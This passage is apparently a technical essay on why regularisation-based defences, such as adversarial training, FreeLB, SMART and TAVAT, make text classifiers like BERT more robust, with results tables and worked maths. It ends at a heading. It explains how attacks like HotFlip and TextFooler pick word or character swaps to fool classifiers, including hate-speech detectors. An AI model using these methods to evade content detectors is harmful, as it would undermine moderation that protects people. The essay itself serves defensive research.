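# Why Regularisation-Based Defences Against Textual Adversarial Perturbations Work, and How Far Theory Justifies Them

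## The defences and the three questions they raise

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative. Most text classifiers are neural networks, and a small change of wording can alter the category a neural network assigns even when a human reader sees no change of meaning. A change chosen for that effect is called an adversarial perturbation. Regularisation-based defences aim to make a classifier less sensitive to such changes during training. They add a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and this term is large when a slight change to the input alters the output. "Regularisation" is the general name for methods that stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The name suits these defences because many of them also reduce errors on unaltered text.

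The weakness matters most where writers have a reason to exploit it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects recent attacks on detectors of harmful posts. In one, look-alike letters and invisible characters cut a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%.

### From words to a loss

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of text attacks, illustrates the problem with the film review "Perfect performance by the actor". A classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, rates the review positive with 99% probability. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the same classifier rate it negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%.

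Between the words and the percentage lie a few steps of arithmetic. The classifier first looks up a word embedding for each word, the vector of numbers by which it represents that word. Write *s* for all the embeddings of the review laid end to end. The layers of the network turn *s* into one score per category, here z₊ for positive and z₋ for negative, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

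p(positive | s) = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A 99% probability of "positive" corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 in its favour, and a probability under 0.5% to a gap of at least 5.3 the other way. Substituting one near-synonym therefore moved the gap by more than nine.

Each training review comes with its correct label *y*, and the loss measures how little probability the classifier gave to that label:

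L(s, y) = −log p(y | s)

The loss is about 0.01 for the original review and above 5 for the version with "spotless". Training adjusts the network's parameters, about 110 million numbers in the standard BERT, to reduce the average loss over the training reviews.

An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input. The natural tool for this is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₛL(s, y), a vector as long as *s* itself. Each entry of *g* is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching number in *s* rises. For a small change *r* to the embeddings,

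L(s + r, y) ≈ L(s, y) + g · r,

where g · r multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, turned this approximation into an attack. Swapping item *a* for item *b* moves one embedding from v_a to v_b, so the estimated rise in the loss is the product of v_b − v_a with the part of *g* that belongs to that position. A single gradient computation thus ranks every possible swap, where a naive attacker would have to run the classifier once per swap. The approximation is only good for short steps, though, and two words can lie some way apart.

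The length of *r* is usually measured by its norm ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition ‖r‖ ≤ ε keeps the perturbed embeddings inside a ball around the original ones, and ε is called the perturbation radius. The ball contains infinitely many points, but only finitely many of them can be the embeddings of actual words, so almost every point in it is a vector that no sentence produces.

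### How an attack works, and how to score it

The swap of "perfect" for "spotless" came from TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can submit texts and see the resulting probabilities but not the gradient. TextFooler first ranks the words by importance, measured by how far the probability of the correct label drops when each word is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it gathers up to 50 words with nearby embeddings and discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a separate neural network. The remaining words form the synonym set, the replacements that the attack allows for that word. If any of them flips the prediction, TextFooler chooses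 the one that stays closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack. On one-sentence film reviews, Jin and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 86.0% for BERT and an accuracy under attack of 11.5%, with about one word in six replaced. Most of the drop came from the choice of which words to replace, since accuracy was still 68.3% when they replaced the same share of words at random positions.

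Character attacks change letters instead of words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, a classifier switched its label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Altered items affected people much less, with the median accuracy of human annotators falling only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Such attacks keep the meaning legible but leave misspellings that a spell checker can catch. Word substitutions get past a spell checker but may change the text's meaning.

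Researchers disagree about how often these attacks change a text's meaning. Jin and colleagues found that human judges gave TextFooler's altered film reviews the same label as the originals in 92% of cases, and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning. The findings differ partly because the first judges assessed whole reviews, and a long review can remain positive or negative overall even if several of its words are poor substitutes. In an example from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), the replacements include "astonishing" for "incredible" and "proficient"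 for "masterful", and the classifier goes from 93% positive to 58% negative. The altered text is slightly odd, and its meaning has changed, since "proficient" direction is fainter praise than "masterful" direction, but the review is still clearly positive, so the classifier has made a real mistake.

Accuracy under attack also depends on the limits placed on the attacker, so a score means little unless those limits are known. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied their method to words, with a strict similarity threshold and at most two replacements, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

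### Which defences are meant

The defences at issue change the loss. In the simplest form, training minimises

L(s, y) + λ R(s, y),

where R is the perturbation term, the part of the loss that depends on how the model behaves on perturbed inputs, and λ sets its weight. R usually looks at the embeddings within radius ε of *s* and penalises the model for the worst result that a quick search can find there. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this idea from images to text, and methods with names such as PGD-K and FreeLB refine the search. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, file the family under adversarial training as regularisation and, where the term needs no labels, virtual adversarial training.

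A simpler remedy keeps the loss function unchanged and adds attacked sentences, with their original labels, to the training data. "Spotless performance by the actor" would be added as another positive review. Jin and colleagues used this method to raise BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on TextFooler's output, and its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. The method can cover only the attacked sentences that someone generates, and the number of possible ones grows exponentially with the length of the text.

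Other defences change the input before classification. Some run a spelling corrector on it. Others give all the synonyms in a group a single code, so that the network receives "perfect" and "spotless" as the same input. These defences work by removing the perturbation, and they need not make the network itself less sensitive to perturbations.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared many of these methods using the same classifier, BERT, and the same limits on the attacker. For example, the attacker could consider at most 50 synonyms per word and change no more than 10% of the words in a film review. The paper's results for TextFooler show why the perturbation term attracted attention.

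| Training method | Film reviews: clean accuracy | Film reviews: accuracy under attack | News: clean accuracy | News: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.1% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 19.1% |
| Attacked texts added to the data | 91.9% | 19.0% | 94.4% | 38.6% |
| Perturbation term: PGD-K | 93.2% | 26.0% | 94.7% | 24.8% |
| Perturbation term: FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 94.7% | 31.6% |
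| Perturbation term: InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.2% | 95.1% | 31.8% |
| Perturbation term: FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 95.1% | 51.5% |

Adding attacked texts slightly lowered clean accuracy on both datasets. Most of the perturbation terms raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, though InfoBERT did not improve clean accuracy on film reviews. But on news, adding attacked texts protected better than PGD-K, FreeLB or InfoBERT. The gains in clean accuracy were small. FreeLB's 0.9-point gain on film reviews amounts to about 225 of 25,000 test reviews, but its 0.2-point gain on news is about 15 of 7,600 articles, too few to need a theoretical explanation.

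### What the survey found missing

Goyal and colleagues end their 2023 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* with a list of open problems. They write that there is "no explanation for these methods for their correctness or high accuracy", referring to defences that put perturbations into the loss function. They also ask how adversarial examples improve performance, and whether the improvement holds against every type of attack or only some.

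The survey's verdict is a little harsh on Miyato and colleagues, who had described their term as a way of stabilising the classifier's output. But a stable output can still be wrong, so their description does not explain the gain in accuracy. The survey's wording also combines questions that need different kinds of answer. "High accuracy" may refer to clean text or to attacked text, and "correctness" suggests a guarantee, which no accuracy figure can provide. The three questions are therefore why clean accuracy rises, why accuracy under attack rises, and what would prove that the defence works.

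The rise in clean accuracy is puzzling because the extra term trains the network on a harder problem than the unperturbed test set poses, which might be expected to reduce its accuracy there. Miyato and colleagues cut the error rate on a standard set of film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21% with a term that uses the correct labels, and to 5.91% with a variant that can also learn from unlabelled reviews. An explanation must also cover the failures. On a smaller set of short review snippets, the same variant on its own raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues guessed that the perturbation term had outweighed the ordinary loss, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

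Accuracy under attack is hard to explain because training and attack operate on different things. Training shifts embeddings by small amounts, to points that correspond to no word, whereas TextFooler replaces one word with another. For this reason Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" and offered it purely as a regulariser. The table suggests that they were too modest, at least for BERT and film reviews. But the character-level experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues give some support to their caution. Training on perturbed embeddings lowered the attacker's success rate from 98.16% to 87.43%, whereas training on real character swaps lowered it to 69.32%. A satisfactory explanation would need to establish when a model that is stable under small shifts in embeddings is also stable under whole-word replacements.

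It would also have to rule out the possibility that the attack merely searched less well. Li and colleagues show this happening with a different kind of defence, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and pools the results. With the same classifier, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when they averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when they took a vote across their predicted labels. Voting hides the small shifts in probability that TextFooler uses to guide its search from one word to the next.

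Accuracy under attack counts the inputs for which one search found no successful perturbation, but others may exist. If ten words in a review have 50 permitted replacements each, there are 51¹⁰ possible versions, roughly 10¹⁷. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, TextFooler queried BERT about 1,100 times per long film review. To prove that the defence works for a review *x* with label *y*, we would have to show that the classifier returns *y* for every version the synonym sets allow, without trying them one by one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof succeeds. A certified defence does not necessarily score well on clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the certified defence RanMASK reached 91.7% clean accuracy on news and 37.9% under TextFooler, both lower than FreeLB++, which has no guarantee.

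## How a perturbation term enters the training loss

The loss L(s, y) + λ R(s, y) is a template, and it defines a method only once R has a formula of its own. Most methods use some version of

R(s, y) = max D(r) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where D measures how badly the perturbation r affects the model. Training then contains one problem inside another. The inner maximisation searches for the worst r while the model's parameters stay fixed, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters while r stays fixed.

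The methods differ mainly in whether D compares the model's output on the perturbed embeddings with the correct label or with its output on the unperturbed ones. They also differ in how many steps the search for r takes, how large ε is and which norm measures it. A perturbation could in principle enter at any layer of the network, but the methods described here all add it to the word embeddings. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), for example, does not perturb the vectors that a model like BERT adds to each word embedding to mark the word's position.

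### Adversarial training on normalised embeddings

Miyato and colleagues worked with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time. Their first method uses the correct labels and gives the perturbed loss the same weight as the ordinary one. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings *s* of the text, in normalised form.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss L(s, y) with respect to *s*.
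3. Set r = ε g / ‖g‖, a vector of length ε that points along the gradient.
4. Compute L(s + r, y), add it to L(s, y), and adjust the parameters to reduce the sum, treating r as a constant.

The third step would solve the inner maximisation exactly if the loss were linear in *s*, because no other vector r of length ε gives a larger g · r. For g = (3, 4) and ε = 1, the step gives r = (0.6, 0.8), and the loss rises by an estimated g · r = 5. The vector (0.8, −0.6) has the same length but gives an estimated rise of zero.

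The same arithmetic shows why random noise is a poor substitute for r. A film review in their data averages 239 words, and each word has 256 numbers, so *s* has about 61,000 entries. With that many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient and typically moves the loss, up or down, by about 1/250 as much as the worst-case vector of the same length. When Miyato and colleagues replaced r with random noise, the error rate on film reviews fell by 0.19 points, compared with 1.18 points when they used the gradient.

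The first step normalises the embeddings so that training cannot shrink the perturbation term simply by enlarging them. Suppose training multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided by 100 the weights that the next layer applies to them. The classifier would give the same output on every text, attacked texts included, but a perturbation of length ε would have a hundredth of its former effect. The perturbation term would almost vanish without any improvement in the classifier. Miyato and colleagues therefore subtract the average embedding from each word's vector and divide by the standard deviation, weighting words by frequency in both calculations. Without a perturbation term, normalisation did not reduce the error rate, which was 7.33% before it and 7.39% after.

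Normalising the embeddings also makes ε easier to interpret. Once each entry has a standard deviation of 1, a word vector of 256 entries has a norm of about 16, and the concatenated vectors of an average review have a norm of about 247. An ε of 5, which worked well on film reviews, is therefore 2% of the whole review's norm, but almost a third of a single word's norm if the perturbation falls entirely on that word.

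Zhu and colleagues dropped the normalisation when they moved to larger models. Pre-training had already set the scale of the embeddings, and brief further training probably can't increase it much, although nothing in their loss prevents this.

### Comparing outputs instead of labels

The second method of Miyato and colleagues, virtual adversarial training, asks only that the output stay the same. D becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities q lies from another set p:

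KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here p is the output on the clean text and q is the output on the perturbed text. The divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical. If the classifier gives a clean review a 99% probability of being positive, the divergence is 0.07 when the perturbation lowers that probability to 90% and 0.64 when it lowers it to 50%.

The search for r cannot start at r = 0, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. The method therefore adds a tiny random vector d to the embeddings and takes the gradient at that point. Close to the minimum, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where the matrix H describes how sharply it curves in each direction, and the gradient at d is approximately Hd. Multiplying by H stretches d most along the direction in which the output is most sensitive. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another,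 d = (1, 1) becomes (100, 1), which points almost entirely in the more sensitive direction. Repeating the multiplication would bring the vector closer to that direction, but in practice the method multiplies once and then rescales the result to length ε. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), which developed the technique mainly on images, reports that computing the gradient of this term takes at most two pairs of forward and backward passes through the network.

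Since this term needs no labels, it covered 50,000 unlabelled film reviews as well as the 25,000 labelled ones. The lower error rate of virtual adversarial training, 5.91%, therefore reflects both a different comparison and three times as much text in the perturbation term. A control experiment partly separates the two. With random noise in place of r and the unlabelled reviews still included, the error rate was 6.78%, so about two fifths of the improvement over the baseline came without searching for a bad direction.

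The comparison and the choice of perturbation are separate parts, which later work recombined freely. For instance, *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) keeps the divergence averaged over labelled and unlabelled texts and changes only the formula for the perturbation r.

### Searching in several steps

A single gradient step relies on the loss being nearly linear out to distance ε. Where the loss curves, the direction that was steepest at the start may not lead to the worst point. Projected gradient ascent corrects its course along the way. (The literature labels it PGD, for projected gradient descent, although the inner search climbs.) It works like this:

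1. Start from a small perturbation r₀, often a random one.
2. Compute the gradient gₜ of the loss at the current point, L(s + rₜ, y).
3. Move a distance α along it, to rₜ + α gₜ / ‖gₜ‖.
4. If the new perturbation is longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. This is the projection.
5. After K rounds, adjust the parameters to reduce L(s + r_K, y).

In this version the ordinary loss seems to have disappeared, but it is still there, since

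L(s + r, y) = L(s, y) + [L(s + r, y) − L(s, y)].

Minimising the perturbed loss is the same as using the template with λ = 1 and the rise in the loss as the perturbation term.

The trouble with this method is its price. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per step, and every round of the search adds another pair. Zhu and colleagues noticed that most of this work goes to waste. The backward pass that yields the gradient with respect to the embeddings can yield the gradient with respect to the parameters at almost no extra cost, yet projected gradient ascent uses the latter only at the final point. Their algorithm, FreeLB, keeps all of them. In each of the K rounds it computes both gradients at s + rₜ, uses one to move the perturbation and adds the other to a running total. Only after the last round does it adjust the parameters, using the average

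(1/K) [∇L(s + r₀, y) + … + ∇L(s + r_{K−1}, y)],

where ∇ is now the gradient with respect to the parameters. The effect is that of training on a batch K times larger, made up of each text at K different distances from the original. An earlier method called FreeAT also reused these gradients, but adjusted the parameters after every round, so each perturbation was designed for a slightly outdated model.

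FreeLB trains on milder perturbations than its description as worst-case training suggests. The average includes the random starting point r₀ but leaves out r_K, the last perturbation of the search. For SST-2, a standard sentiment classification test that uses film-review sentences, Zhu and colleagues chose ε = 0.6, α = 0.1 and K = 2. By their formula, the random start has a length of about 0.35. The model therefore trains on the random start and on that start plus one gradient step of 0.1, and neither perturbation is near the edge of the ball.

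Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass, so successive rounds of the search would normally attack slightly different networks. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same selection through all K rounds. Without this precaution, FreeLB lost 39% of its gain on one small dataset, 51% on another and 67% on a third.

### SMART, ALUM and TAVAT

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses exactly the template's loss, with λ set to 1, 3 or 5. It addresses a problem in fine-tuning, where a large model already trained on general text is trained further on a specific task, often with only a few thousand examples, which it can easily memorise. The smoothness term penalises changes in output near the training examples. Like virtual adversarial training, it compares two outputs, but it adds the divergence in both directions, KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), and for tasks where the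 output is a number it uses the squared difference instead. *SMART* also has a proximal step that keeps each update from changing the model's outputs too much.

The search in SMART is a single gradient step inside a very small region. SMART limits the largest entry of r rather than its Euclidean length, so every entry may move by up to ε, here 0.00001. A Euclidean radius limits the perturbation of the text as a whole, so the search can concentrate it on a few sensitive words. For a text of 50 tokens (the words or pieces of words that these models read) with 1,024 numbers per token, the Euclidean length of r in SMART would be about 0.002 even if every entry moved by the full amount. FreeLB, on the same model, uses radii between 0.15 and 0.6, which are roughly a hundred times larger, yet the two methods give similar gains on most tasks. SMART's gains are therefore hard to explain with a theory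 that requires perturbations large enough to resemble a change of word.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the term back into pre-training, where the model learns to fill in hidden words. Their algorithm, ALUM, again compares the model's output on the perturbed input with its output on the clean input, rather than with the correct label, which here is the hidden word. Several other words would often fit the gap just as well, so training the model to predict that one word under every perturbation would reinforce an arbitrary choice. The researchers set λ to 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. To save time, they trained with the ordinary loss first and added the perturbation term later.

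TAVAT goes back to the correct labels, in spite of its full name, Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, built it on FreeLB and added a separate perturbation for each token. They objected to starting every search from random noise, since the same word occurs in many texts and the bad direction for it may well be similar in all of them. TAVAT therefore stores the latest perturbation for every token in the vocabulary and starts from there the next time the token appears. It also scales each token's perturbation by the ratio

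nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / maxⱼ ‖ηⱼ‖,

where ηᵢ is the current perturbation of token i. Tokens that matter more to the loss thus get more room, while the total still has to fit within ε.

| Method | What the term compares | Inner steps | Norm | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbed output with label | 1 | Euclidean | 5 works well on film reviews (normalised embeddings) |
| Virtual adversarial training | Perturbed output with clean output | 1 | Euclidean | 5 works well on film reviews (normalised embeddings) |
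| FreeLB | Perturbed output with label, averaged over the search | 2 or 3 | Euclidean | 0.15 to 0.6 |
| SMART (smoothness term) | Perturbed output with clean output, both directions | 1 | Largest entry | 0.00001 |
| ALUM | Perturbed output with clean output | 1 | Largest entry | 0.00001 |
| TAVAT | Perturbed output with label, averaged over the search | As FreeLB | Euclidean, scaled by token | As FreeLB |

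### The gains in clean accuracy

These papers were mostly about clean accuracy, and a theory has to explain their results. The results surprised people who knew the work on images, where, as Zhu and colleagues recall, adversarial training had cut accuracy on unaltered pictures by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another.

Miyato and colleagues improved on their LSTM baseline on all five of their datasets, not only on film reviews. On Amazon reviews of electronics, the error rate fell from 6.24% to 5.61% with the labelled term, 5.54% with the virtual term and 5.40% with both. On Reuters news articles, sorted into 55 topics, it fell from 7.40% to 7.12%, 7.05% and 6.97% respectively. Even on a set of Wikipedia pages with 560,000 labelled training examples, the virtual term reduced an already low error rate from 0.90% to 0.76%.

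Later papers mostly report results on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Jiang et al. and Li and Qiu report identical baseline scores for the standard version of BERT, so their results are easy to compare. The table gives scores on the development sets, which researchers can check as often as they like. The CoLA column, for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, shows a correlation multiplied by 100, and the other columns show percentages of correct answers. MNLI and RTE test whether one passage follows from another, and MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. The FreeLB figures come from a rerun by Li and Qiu, and the SMART figures include the proximal step.

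| Fine-tuning of BERT | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 393,000 | 67,000 | 8,500 | 3,700 | 2,500 |
| Ordinary loss | 84.5 | 92.9 | 54.7 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
| FreeLB | 85.3 | 93.4 | 58.9 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 93.0 | 59.1 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| TAVAT | 85.7 | 93.7 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 74.0 |

The gain is about one point on the largest dataset and between 6.5 and 10.5 points on the smallest. Differences between the tasks could explain some of this gap, but Li and Qiu also trained on subsets of MNLI and found that TAVAT helped more with 2,000 training pairs than with the full set. The term seems to help most where the model would otherwise overfit.

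Scores on small datasets are also noisy. The RTE development set has 277 pairs, so one pair is worth almost 0.4 points and TAVAT's 4.0-point lead over FreeLB amounts to 11 pairs. On the hidden test sets, which GLUE's server scores, the RTE lead shrinks to 0.9 points (71.0% against 70.1%, with BERT at 66.4%), and FreeLB leads on MNLI (85.7% against 85.2%). Both methods still beat the baseline there, so the gain from a perturbation term is better established than the ranking of the variants.

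Stronger models gain less from FreeLB. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 356 million parameters and far more pre-training, FreeLB raised the median score over five runs from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, from 85.6% to 88.1% on RTE and from 96.6% to 96.8% on SST-2. The baseline's runs on RTE had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, not much smaller than the 2.5-point gain. On common-sense questions, FreeLB added 1.25 points on the development set, but its test score of 72.2% was only 0.1 points above the published score for ordinary fine-tuning.

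An ablation by Jiang and colleagues complicates the idea that resistance to perturbations is what raises accuracy. They removed the parts of SMART one at a time. On MNLI, the smoothness term alone gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the proximal step alone. On RTE, however, the proximal step alone reached 70.8%, only one sentence pair fewer than the full method's 71.2%. The proximal step therefore produced almost all of the full method's 7.7-point gain on RTE without perturbing any input.

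In the other experiment, Li and Qiu took the perturbations that TAVAT had stored for each token, added them permanently to BERT's embeddings, and fine-tuned as usual. Accuracy on RTE rose from 63.5% to 72.0%, and even perturbations stored while training on the grammar task raised it to 70.0%. It is odd that these vectors give a better starting point, since they came from a search for changes that increase the loss. Part of the benefit evidently lies in the embeddings themselves and carries over between tasks.

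Liu and colleagues ran the most careful control for training time. They pre-trained BERT for a million steps, using ALUM in the second half, and compared it with an ordinary BERT that trained for 1.6 million steps and took about as long. On SQuAD 1.1, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, the standard BERT scored 88.5, the longer-trained one 89.6 and the ALUM version 90.8. Extra training time therefore explains nearly half of the apparent gain. All three models had the same ordinary fine-tuning, so the rest of the gain must have lasted through a stage of training that had no perturbation term. The contrast was sharper for RoBERTa-large, where a further 100,000 steps of ordinary pre-training left MNLI accuracy almost unchanged (90.2% to 90.3%), while the same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9%.

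More recent results are mixed. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, fine-tuned three models on four classification datasets with the default settings of a software library. FreeLB raised clean accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations and TAVAT in 9, by at most 1.4 points. Projected gradient ascent lowered it in 7 of the 12. All three methods perturb embeddings and compare the output with the correct label, so doing both does not guarantee a gain. FreeLB may do better because it averages over milder perturbations, though tuning the settings to each dataset might have narrowed the difference. A stated radius can also overstate the size of the perturbation. The default limit was 1, but five steps of 0.03 from a starting point at most 0.05 away can reach only 0.2, so the projection never had any effect.

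### What the training costs

Wang and Lin also measured the time to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, as a multiple of ordinary training time. SIQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations.

| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

With five inner steps, projected gradient ascent requires six pairs of forward and backward passes where ordinary training requires one, which is consistent with the 6.3-fold training time measured on SST-2. FreeLB avoids only the final pair, so it should take about five times as long as ordinary training, but it took only 2.6 times as long. Its measured advantage must therefore come partly from the software as well as from reusing gradients. Defences without an inner search in the same comparison took 1.0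 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

A single inner step takes less computation than several. Liu and colleagues report that an ALUM step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary training step. That increase is still considerable in pre-training, where their BERT run used 16 GPUs for ten days. The search for perturbations happens only during training, so the finished model classifies text as quickly as one trained in the ordinary way.

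## The perturbation term as a penalty on sensitivity

Most of the extra training time goes into the search for bad perturbations. When the perturbation radius ε is small, a short calculation can replace that search, because the worst-case loss then depends only on how steeply the loss rises around the clean text. Training on worst-case perturbations then amounts to penalising the model's sensitivity, which is the simplest explanation of why these defences work. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, suggest that adversarial training regularises text classifiers well partly because ordinary ones are too sensitive to small changes of wording.

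### The slope of the loss

The starting point is the approximation behind HotFlip, L(s + r, y) ≈ L(s, y) + g · r, whose error is of order ‖r‖². If that error is negligible, the inner maximisation only has to make g · r as large as possible within the radius. The largest value of g · r over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ 1 has a name, the dual norm of g, and the symbol ‖g‖∗. With radius ε the maximum is ε times as large, so

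max L(s + r, y) ≈ L(s, y) + ε‖g‖∗ over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

The dual norm depends on how the method measures r. If it limits the Euclidean length of r, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of g, and the maximum lies at r = εg/‖g‖, the single gradient step that Miyato and colleagues take. If it limits the largest absolute entry of r, as SMART and ALUM do, every entry can move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For g = (3, 4), the dual norm is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second.

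In the template L(s, y) + λ R(s, y), the perturbation term R(s, y) is now ε‖g‖∗. The radius ε and the weight λ are now interchangeable, since doubling either doubles the penalty.

How small ε must be depends on how fast the gradient changes. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, the estimate is wrong by at most ½βε². For a large network, β is usually unknown. Some methods, such as SMART, keep the radius tiny. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), which fine-tuned BERT by training a small set of added parameters, found the best trade-off at a radius of 0.0001 per entry, where the perturbed loss was consistently higher than the clean loss but the perturbed embeddings stayed close to the originals.

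### A worked example

A logistic classifier with two input features is simple enough that the estimate can be checked against the exact answer. Its score is z = w · x, its probability for the label +1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and its loss for that label is log(1 + exp(−z)). Take w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 0.5). The score is 1.5, the probability 0.818 and the loss 0.201. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −(1 − p)w, which has a length of 0.408.

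Because the score is linear in x, the worst perturbation of length ε points opposite to w. It lowers the score by ε‖w‖ = 2.236ε, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−1.5 + 2.236ε)).

| Radius ε | Exact worst-case loss | First-order estimate | Estimate with the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.299 | 0.283 | 0.298 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.405 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 1.127 | 0.609 | 0.982 |

At ε = 0.2 the slope accounts for 0.082 of the 0.098 rise in the loss. At ε = 1 it accounts for less than half, because the estimate uses a constant slope of 0.408 per unit of distance, whereas the true slope increases towards 2.236 as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label.

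The shortfall matters most at the decision boundary, which is 1.5/2.236 = 0.67 away from x. A perturbation of length 1 crosses it and changes the predicted label. The exact loss of 1.127 reflects this change because it is above 0.693, the loss at even odds. The first-order estimate of 0.609 is below that threshold, so this example would look safe under a penalty on the gradient alone.

The model can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident without becoming any more stable. Multiplying w by five raises the score to 7.5 but leaves the decision boundary where it was, so the same perturbations flip the prediction. Yet the length of the gradient falls from 0.408 to 0.006, because the loss is almost flat where the classifier is very confident. At ε = 0.2, even the exact worst-case loss falls, from 0.299 to 0.005. Scaling w up increases the worst-case loss only if the radius reaches past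 the boundary, as it does at ε = 1, where the loss rises from 1.127 to 3.705.

### Comparing outputs penalises curvature

Virtual adversarial training penalises the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs, which is approximately ½ rᵀHr for a small perturbation. The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the divergence. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which H only stretches a vector, and the eigenvalues are the amounts of stretching. The expression rᵀHr is largest when r points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, so

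max KL ≈ ½ε²λ_max over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

For a classifier with two categories, H has a simple form. Write *m* for the gap between the two scores and *p* for the probability of one category. Then

H = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ,

which has one non-zero eigenvalue, λ_max = p(1 − p)‖∇m‖². Penalising the curvature of the divergence thus means penalising the squared slope of the score gap, weighted by how unsure the classifier is. The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as confidence grows, so the loophole remains open.

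In the logistic example ∇m is simply w, and λ_max is 0.818 × 0.182 × 5 = 0.746. At ε = 0.2 the formula gives a divergence of 0.0149, against an exact worst case of 0.0163. The first-order estimate of the loss fell short by this same exact value, and the two quantities also agree at ε = 1, where both are 0.518. They agree because, whenever the scores are linear in the input, the rise in the loss under a perturbation equals g · r plus the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs. A term that uses the label therefore penalises both slope and divergence, while virtual adversarial training penalises only the divergence. In a deep network the scores are not linear in the input, so the identity holds only approximately.

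Making the radius ε ten times smaller makes the label-based term ten times smaller but the output-based term a hundred times smaller. This makes SMART's tiny radius even more puzzling. For a text of 50 tokens, the squared length of SMART's perturbation is at most about 0.000005, and its two-way divergence is roughly λ_max times that number. For the term to add even 0.01 to the loss at a weight of 1, λ_max would have to be about 2,000. With two categories, the score gap would then have to change by almost 90 per unit of distance. Large models may be that steep in their worst direction, but if they aren't, SMART's smoothness term adds almost nothing to the loss.

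### Random noise penalises average curvature

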